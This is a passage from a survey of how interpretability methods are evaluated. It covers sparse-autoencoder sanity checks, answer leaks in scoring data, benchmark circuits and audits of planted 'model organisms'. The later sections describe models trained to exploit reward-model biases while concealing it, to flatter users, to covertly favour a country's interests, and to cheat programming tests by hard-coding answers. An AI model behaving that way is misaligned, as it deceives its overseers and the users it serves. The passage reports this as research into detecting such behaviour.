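An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the subject model intact and restricted one part of the SAE at a time. One version fixed the directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined what activated each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8, which means within about 37 degrees.

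On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. With GPT-4o mini as scorer, their average detection accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. Their reconstructions were somewhat worse, explaining 79% of the variance instead of 85%. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

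The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on editing, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. The exception was a test of how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Random fixed directions scored 0.70 on this test, the same as full training, where guessing would score 0.50. The SAE had 73,728 features, so some are likely to line up with almost any concept by luck, which is the same problem as in the salmon study.

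"Random directions" therefore misleadingly describes the closest matches. The soft-frozen SAE learns its encoder freely, and 37 degrees is a large move in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A direction that moves that far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that was perpendicular to its starting point. The experiment shows that an SAE can score well while staying near a random start, which is a weaker result than showing that random features score well. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

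They also tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well have found the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two settings, where some directions were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

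### Scores without an explanation

A scorer is supposed to use the explanation, but the test items can reveal the answer without it. Chen found such a leak in the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, where the software marks activating and non-activating excerpts differently. In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. A non-activating excerpt has no active tokens, so the software marks *n* tokens at pseudo-random positions, where *n* is the average number of active tokens per activating excerpt, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the 30% rule leaves unmarked, so non-activating excerpts tend to have more marks.

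Suppose a feature activates on only three tokens of an excerpt, with values 10, 2 and 1. Only the first token reaches 30% of the maximum, so the excerpt gets one mark. If the other activating excerpts are similar, *n* is 3 and every non-activating excerpt gets three marks. Anyone who answers "no" to excerpts with three marks and "yes" to the rest will be right every time, without knowing what the feature is supposed to mean.

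In 1,001 runs covering 500 features of GPT-2 small, non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9. The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the site's scoring software. The software also reproduced the stored order of the items in every run.

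The comparison is slightly unfair, because Chen gave the rule the value of *n*, which the software computes from the true activations. A rule that doesn't need *n* is to answer "yes" for any excerpt with fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in the run. On 500 further features, with the rule fixed in advance, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On the 27 available runs for Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

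It is possible to calculate the best score that any such rule could get. Let $s$ be whatever the rule uses, such as the number of marks. Let $P_+(s)$ be the share of activating excerpts with that value and $P_-(s)$ the share of non-activating ones. If the rule says "yes" with probability $g(s)$, its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_s g(s)P_+(s) + 1 - \sum_s g(s)P_-(s)\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_s g(s)\,[P_+(s) - P_-(s)]\Big)$$

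To make the last sum as large as possible, the rule should always say "yes" where $P_+(s)$ is larger than $P_-(s)$ and never where it is smaller. The sum then equals the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV}), \qquad \text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |P_+(s) - P_-(s)|$$

Here is an example with made-up shares.

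| Number of marks | Activating excerpts | Non-activating excerpts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | +0.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | +0.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 80% | −0.7 |

The distance is ½(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.7, so no rule based on the number of marks can score above ½(1 + 0.7) = 0.85. Answering "yes" when an excerpt has one or two marks reaches this bound, because it accepts 90% of activating excerpts and rejects 80% of the others. If activating and non-activating excerpts had the same distribution of marks, the distance would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. On Neuronpedia, every non-activating excerpt has *n* marks, but only about 6% of activating ones do. The distance is therefore about 0.94 and the bound about 0.97, which the counting rule reaches.

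Simulation scores can also be raised without an explanation, by using the positions of tokens or excerpts. Neuronpedia centres its GPT-2 excerpts on the strongest activation, so in 91% of activating excerpts the peak is on the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. The data that OpenAI released with its neuron explanations lists each neuron's top five excerpts first. For a sample of 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives 0.227, higher than the 0.160 that GPT-4 achieved with the explanations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

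### What the leaks change

Chen found no sign that either of the two main scorers took the shortcut of counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did accept activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked, but those excerpts may be harder to judge. Chen then removed the leak by giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of an activating one. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's changed by only 0.001, so Llama was evidently using something other than the marks.

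The leaks therefore cast doubt on what a score of 0.84 means, but they don't show that comparisons between scores are wrong. For 49 features, Chen compared scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts with scores on ordinary web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the position of the peak had reordered them. The test may have missed a real effect, because even when Chen planted a position cue, the scores rose but the ranking barely changed, so the test never had a clear reordering to detect.

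Chen also rescored a pair of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with matched marks. The difference between their scores changed by 0.004, much less than the published gap of 0.03. However, the local scorer hadn't reproduced that gap even with the original marks, so this result is only modestly reassuring about published comparisons.

The best evidence that scorers can use explanations comes from shuffling them. On the web text, always guessing the central token gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev reached 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations of other features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. An explanation that helps this much must contain information about when the feature is active.

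Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get on the same items without the explanation. The scorer should beat that rule when given the real explanation, but not when given a shuffled one.

### Descriptions learned from false guesses

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) allow another kind of control. Their training starts from Claude's guesses about what an activation represents, then rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activation. If this reward favours true descriptions, training should correct bad guesses. Researchers tested this by changing Claude's guesses before training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B.

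They first ended each of Claude's descriptions with an irrelevant sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, after the Roman senator Cato. The NLA learned to copy the sentence during the warm start, but dropped it entirely within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. Descriptions have a maximum length, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to reconstruct anything.

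In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the description itself, for instance by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. The share of the NLA's descriptions that mentioned Carthage was 9% after 100 training steps, 0.6% after 200 and 0.2% at the end, and the remaining mentions showed no affection for the city. Training can therefore remove material unrelated to the activation.

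It did not remove falsehoods. The researchers next told Claude to write descriptions related to the text but entirely false. After a warm start on these descriptions, the NLA explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 61% for an NLA that started from normal guesses. By the end of reinforcement learning, the gap had narrowed to 68% against 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts.

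| Claude's guesses | Variance explained at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the false descriptions slightly truer and the normal ones much less true, and it improved reconstruction for both. These figures measure whether claims are true of the text, so the share of faithful claims could be even lower.

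One reason may be that the descriptions contained a small amount of very useful true information. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the last token is especially useful for reconstructing an activation. An NLA trained only on the part of Claude's descriptions about the last token reached 67%. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways, so the reconstructor could learn to decode them. For example, a false claim about medieval fishing villages can carry information if it tends to appear with texts about textiles.

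The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the text that Anthropic used in its training run for Qwen. The claims from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 are true much more often, despite a lower explained variance of 61%, so the false-guess result might be weaker in a large model. But that comparison also fits the main finding that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to whether a description is true. Changing the rabbit to a mouse in a description and seeing the rhyme change is better evidence, because it tests one particular claim.

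### The same features under different settings

None of these controls measures how much a score depends on ordinary choices, such as which excerpts the explainer happens to see. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four of them for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. They changed the body of text, the random sample of excerpts, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the explanation. For each change they calculated the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

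$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance of one feature's score from sample to sample is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues count that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores agree less than chance would predict. In the table, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

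| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Sample of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Differences in scores between bodies of text are the easiest to justify, since a feature for legal language may have a clear meaning in contracts and none in computer code. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Even a new random sample from the same text, which should make little difference, reordered the features almost completely. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one sample overlapped with the best ten in another about as much as two sets of ten chosen at random would.

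Of these scores, only fuzzing changed greatly when the explanation was merely reworded. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, because a score this noisy can't agree closely with any other measure. The two studies used different models and excerpts, which may explain some of the conflict.

Averaging over features hides these changes in individual scores. If two features score 0.9 and 0.5 on one sample and 0.5 and 0.9 on the next, the average is 0.7 both times. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. A researcher could reasonably report such an average for a whole SAE, but has much less reason to pick out its "most interpretable" features for further study.

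Even the averages are risky for comparing SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Design accounted for at most 11% in any test. That was for detection on Apertus, where the body of text accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate. Each condition had at most 267 features, and all the experiments used one scorer and one layer per model. A low ICC can also mean that the features in a sample are about equally easy to explain, so their order would be unstable under any scoring method.

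Chen's rankings were steadier, but Chen kept each feature's explanation fixed and compared one scorer on two sets of text, which removes much of the variation that van der Ben and colleagues measured. They suggest repeating any evaluation with several random samples before comparing SAEs, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Repetition would not have exposed the marks on Neuronpedia, though, because a leak present in every run adds no variation between runs.

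## Tests on networks whose workings are known in advance

A control experiment shows what score a method gets when there is nothing to find, but not whether a high-scoring explanation of a real mechanism is right. To check that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know, so they build one. Some write a function or program by hand. Others train a secret into an ordinary language model and see whether an automated method can find it.

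### Functions written by hand

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 functions built to resemble parts of a trained network. One returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. Others imitate polysemantic neurons by responding to two unrelated subjects, such as winter sports and botany. An agent can test a function on any inputs it chooses, such as Japan, Mexico and Peru, and must then describe the function in words or code.

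The best agent in *FIND*, which used a language model of the time, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. A typical mistake was to give the general rule, such as "capital cities", without the exception. The agents could experiment on the functions but saw only inputs and outputs, so *FIND* did not test whether they could work out what happens inside a network.

### Programs compiled into transformers

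Researchers can put a known mechanism inside a network by compiling a RASP program into a transformer with Tracr. One such program, which has two main steps, calculates at each position the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

1. For each letter $j$, set $b_j$ to 1 if the letter is "x" and to 0 otherwise.
2. At each position $i$, average these values over all the letters so far:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} b_j$$

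For the input "c, x, a", the first step gives 0, 1, 0 and the second gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The first step uses only one letter at a time, so Tracr assigns it to an MLP layer. The second combines positions, so Tracr assigns it to an attention head in the next layer. A head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to, and if it attends equally to every letter so far, that average is the fraction.

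Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, therefore uses Tracr's output only as a template for training new transformers. During training, activations are swapped between inputs, and the transformer is trained to give the answers the program would give if the matching variables were swapped. A penalty discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The finished networks have weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained ones, and a map records which component carries out each step. In the running-fraction network, the averaging moved from head 0 to head 2 of the second layer.

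The penalty also makes these networks tidier than most. It would suppress components like the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which help make natural circuits hard to explain.

### HyVE's results

Khan and colleagues used these maps to write AgenticInterpBench, an answer key for the 163 components of 84 circuits. They left out the two indirect-object networks because an agent might remember the published answer. Each component has a short description and one of five role labels. An *indicator* detects a property of one token, a *mapper* transforms one position in some other way, and a *combiner* merges several signals. An *aggregator* summarises several positions, and a *router* copies information from one position to another.

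They then tested HyVE, their agent that guesses what each component does and checks the guess by intervening. In the running-fraction network, it found that the MLP layer's output for "x" was a distance of 2.65 from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of each other. Swapping in the output for "c" had 97% of the effect of changing the letter itself. HyVE correctly labelled the layer an indicator.

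The table gives the results for all 84 circuits with four language models running the agent. Two judge models graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower grade counted.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Average description grade | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
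| Whole tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role labels are less impressive than they look, because simple guessing would get 64% of them right. All the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and the components with other roles are all MLP layers. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators. Someone who knew these proportions could reach 64% without running the network, by labelling every MLP layer "mapper" and every head "aggregator". Qwen barely beat that. The score for whole tasks is also inflated, because the agent can often work out the task from the example inputs and outputs it sees. The description grades are the best measure of whether HyVE understood the components, and they are the lowest of the three.

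Most failures came after the first hypothesis. Khan and colleagues rated a sample of 17 components by hand, from 0 to 2. With the three commercial models, nearly every hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, for an average of 1.94. The plans for testing them were weaker, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half its code runs failed, often because of ordinary mistakes such as mismatched array sizes, so it never properly tested many of its hypotheses.

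Skipping the tests lowered the share of correctly described tasks by only 1 to 14 percentage points, and Claude still got 73% of the role labels right. Many of HyVE's correct answers must therefore have begun as good guesses. A correct guess gets the same score whether or not it was tested, but when there is no answer key to score against, testing is the only way to tell good guesses from bad ones.

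Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama 3 8B, using a published circuit of ten components that adds three numbers. The circuit had no built-in answer key, so they worked out each component's reference role with their own interventions. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had done best on whole tasks in the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. When a component's activation indicated the answer, Gemini often concluded that the component helped cause it, even if disabling the component made little difference. This is a single circuit, but it suggests that a ranking from small compiled programs may not hold in a real language model.

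### A model with a hidden objective

Safety researchers are more interested in behaviour that might be hidden in a large model. To test their methods, they train a hidden behaviour into an ordinary language model and call the result a *model organism*. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

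The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to establish that the model knows it is exploiting known biases, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

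In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions. They report that an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the training data, won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and then found that the NLA's output described the choice as a known reward-model bias.

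This is better evidence than a reconstruction score, because the NLA led the agent to a cause that the researchers knew was correct. The NLA's training text didn't mention the fictional study, but the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model and so inherited its knowledge.

But the agent still failed about six times in seven, and the researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When an NLA was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its output mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which probably favours NLAs, although they fixed the rules before grading all the runs.

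The NLA's benefit also depended on which data the agent could search. When it could search only the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, it did well by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing. When it could also search the later training data, it mostly looked there and won less often, and the NLA did help. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on general text didn't help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the model's underlying objective.

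### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

A single model can't show how well a method works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one tougher than the other.

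An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool had a second language model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, without using the suspect model's internals.

Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some tools found good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general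 questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, looked more closely at why some tools help and others don't. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each input has ten fields (colour, horsepower and so on), and the rule uses one to four of them. An agent sees a model's decisions on ten inputs, with or without a tool's output for those inputs, and must predict the model's decisions on others. The table shows the agent's accuracy on models that weren't trained to explain themselves, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

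| Added to the ten decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% |
| SAE features | 74.9% |
| Logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores | 74.6% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |
| No agent: a vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions | 77.1% |

Only the gradient methods helped. They estimate how much the decision would change if a field changed slightly, so a field that the rule ignores gets a low score. Logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used that field. Such a tool can correctly show that the model represents the car's colour without showing whether colour matters to the decision.

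Two comparisons in *Pando* show how easily someone can overrate a tool. The vote among decision trees had no access to the network, but it beat most of the tools because it assumed the right form of rule. And when Zhong and colleagues trained models to give their true reasons, asking for those reasons led to 81.8% accuracy, better than any interpretability tool. Asking models trained to give false reasons led to 73.1%. In a benchmark that doesn't control for this, a tool may seem to uncover hidden information that someone could have got by asking the model.

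### What an activation oracle can learn to miss

In the earlier test by Karvonen and colleagues, activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, sometimes named a secret word that a model was hinting at. Those oracles had been trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned to keep a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can do much worse after training on the suspect model's own activations, though an auditor might expect it to do better.

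One experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B trained to give clues to one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. Oracles were then trained on activations from different versions of the model, always with the same general questions. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same word named it only 35% of the time.

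The activations clearly contained the word, because the first oracle could identify it. The oracles that failed also contained it, since a simple classifier could identify the word from their internal activations far more often than chance, but their later layers made them less likely to output it. When the researchers removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23, the correct word became more likely again. They also trained a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

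This may be because a signal present in every training example doesn't help the oracle answer any particular question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. A real hidden objective could be just as constant, so an oracle's failure to mention one is weak evidence that there is none. The effect was smaller and all the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the word. All the experiments used one base model and five words.

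The 94% is also far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same game. The studies differ in several ways, including the base model, but one likely reason for the gap is that ordinary chat made up 90% of the earlier models' fine-tuning data, while the models behind the 94% figure had trained only on the game.

### How much depends on the planting

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, directly tested the effect of the training method. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted the training so that each version of a habit showed up about equally often. Activation oracles let an investigator identify the habit 41.1% of the time on average. They then had fresh models learn the habits by imitating the first models' answers. The new models behaved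 similarly, but the success rate fell to 16.3%.

The most realistic method was to work the habit into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. Models made this way were usually among the hardest to read, with an average of 10.8%. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the one habit tested, so chance in training is unlikely to explain these gaps. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual planting texts are written in an odd style that leaves a trace in the activations, and that students don't pick it up because they see only ordinary-looking answers. If so, many published success rates are too high.

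Planting a rule in a model can also make an interpretation method look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that planting the rule had damaged them. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The damage may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and the two training methods may differ in other ways that matter.

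Even a well-made model organism has a behaviour that somebody chose. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in real conversations, and edited the prompts to investigate its causes. For example, the parameter names "max" and "min" misled Gemma 3 27B when it read a short function called randomNum. It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

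These experiments provide known answers without anything having to be planted in the network. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions, for two subject models and with three language models as the agent. The tools' outputs usually included references to both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

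The contrast with the hidden-objective audit is not entirely fair to the tools, because the tasks differ as well as the behaviours. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has to think of it first, and a single suggestive phrase can be enough to prompt the idea. In this test, the proposed edit already supplied the hypothesis, and the agent only had to judge whether it was true. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also barred the agent from intervening on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

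## Comparison with published human analyses, and re-running the research

There is no known correct interpretation of an ordinary trained network, so the nearest substitute is what human researchers concluded after studying it. One way to use their work is to give an agent a problem that researchers have already solved and compare its answer with theirs. Another is to rerun the code from a finished piece of research and check whether the results support the conclusions.

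### Marking an agent against published circuits

Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuit analyses and had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the same components. Two analyses cover the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. The others cover greater-than, three-letter acronyms, the colours of objects, and *entity tracking*, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model predicts what one of the boxes contains. The circuits have 8 to 64 components. The original researchers sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups, such as the name movers, and described each group.

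The agent receives 20 example prompts and investigates one component at a time. It can look at where a head attends, patch its activation, or convert its output into token scores with the logit lens. Like HyVE, it alternates between hypotheses and experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorts the finished descriptions into groups without running anything further.

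Haklay and colleagues used three measures of agreement with the original analyses.

- *Component functionality accuracy.* A judge model, GPT-5, reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published group description that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy.* The judge does the same with the description of each group the agent formed. Each group's score is the share of its components that belong to the published group the judge picked, and the final score is the average over groups.
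- *Component assignment accuracy.* This ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible match, and reports the share that do. If the agent's groups are {9.6, 9.9} and {10.0, 7.3} and the published groups are {9.6, 9.9, 10.0} and {7.3}, the best pairing matches three heads out of four.

The agent scored fairly well on most tasks but seldom matched the published analysis completely. A much simpler *one-shot* baseline gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts and asked for a description straight away. It did about as well as the agent, so the agent's 6,382 tool calls brought no consistent gain.

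That may be partly because the measures ignore how a system reached its answer and much of what the answer contains. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small works only with the names of people, not companies. This claim does not appear in the published analysis. The judge only had to choose among six descriptions, so the extra claim could be right or wrong without affecting the grade.

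The choice can also be very easy. In the greater-than circuit, the two published groups are the four MLP layers and the eight attention heads, so anyone who can tell a head from an MLP layer could sort all twelve correctly. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a single group.

### Errors and gaps in the published answers

Some disagreements came from problems with the original analysis. The published account of the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still suit the sentences that the original researchers studied, but it is a poor general description of the head.

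The large group in the entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem. The original researchers called its 40 members "value fetcher" heads, which attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object at least half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of cases and head 14.13 in 2%. The output of head 24.5 most favoured a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time, so an agent that described this head accurately would lose marks. The label still has some basis, because nearly all the heads did better than the roughly 14% expected from picking one of seven objects at random.

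Published circuits can also be incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When everything outside the published indirect-object circuit was replaced by averages, the circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15% of those it gets wrong. On the other 85%, the circuit gave the correct name. Overall agreement hides this because the model makes few mistakes. In one test set of 26,000 sentences it made 225, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model over 99% of the time.

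Many mistakes are near ties, in which a small omission can change the answer. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers given by equally narrow margins. They then searched for heads to put back, each at a particular position in the sentence. Restoring 63 of these head-position pairs raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14% to 75% on the large test set, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits found by automatic search reproduced only 11% to 42% of the mistakes under the same conditions.

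So an agent could repeat the published account of this circuit perfectly and still be unable to explain most of the model's errors, which are often what an auditor cares about most.

### Memorised answers

The indirect-object circuit is well known, and language models' training data includes descriptions of it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads by number. It got all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads right, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled several of the heads, but it credited the work to Anthropic and got the paper's title wrong.

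Any memorisation was hard to see from the agent's work. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original terms. In one exception, the one-shot system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Claude's answers were also imperfect, but that doesn't rule out memorisation.

A model can also guess well without having memorised anything when a task, such as looking up what is in a box, has few sensible solutions. Claude said it did not know the entity-tracking circuit, yet it outlined a similar algorithm from a single example prompt.

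To find out whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The agent receives the true results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot system hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell substantially.

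The fall shows that the experiments matter, since a system that only repeated the published answer would have done equally well at every noise level. Memory could still play a part when the results are clean, because an agent that remembers the answer might drop it when the results plainly contradict it but rely on it when they look roughly as expected.

The flat stretch below 0.7 is just as ambiguous. It could come from memory, or the agent might be able to detect the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention and ten other tokens 0.02 each. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.25, while the token that received the 0.8 in the shuffle gets about 0.57, so the wrong token gets the most attention in that sentence. But if each sentence has its own shuffle, that wrong token changes each time, while the correct name always has about 0.25. Anyone who compares ten sentences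 could spot the pattern without having heard of the circuit.

If an agent has memorised the published labels, matching them is no evidence that they are right. Suppose 90% of published labels are right, and an agent working independently chooses the right one of six labels 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other five. The agent then agrees with the published label in about 72% of cases, and a match raises confidence in that label from 90% to over 99%. An agent that only remembers the published labels agrees every time, so confidence stays at 90%. The independent agent disagrees with the published label in about 28% of cases. It is right in 29% of these disagreements, but the test counts them all as errors.

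Agreement between models has the same weakness. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement among three explainers as a sign that a feature's label is reliable, but checks that agreement against several scoring methods because the explainers may share biases.

### Swapping heads

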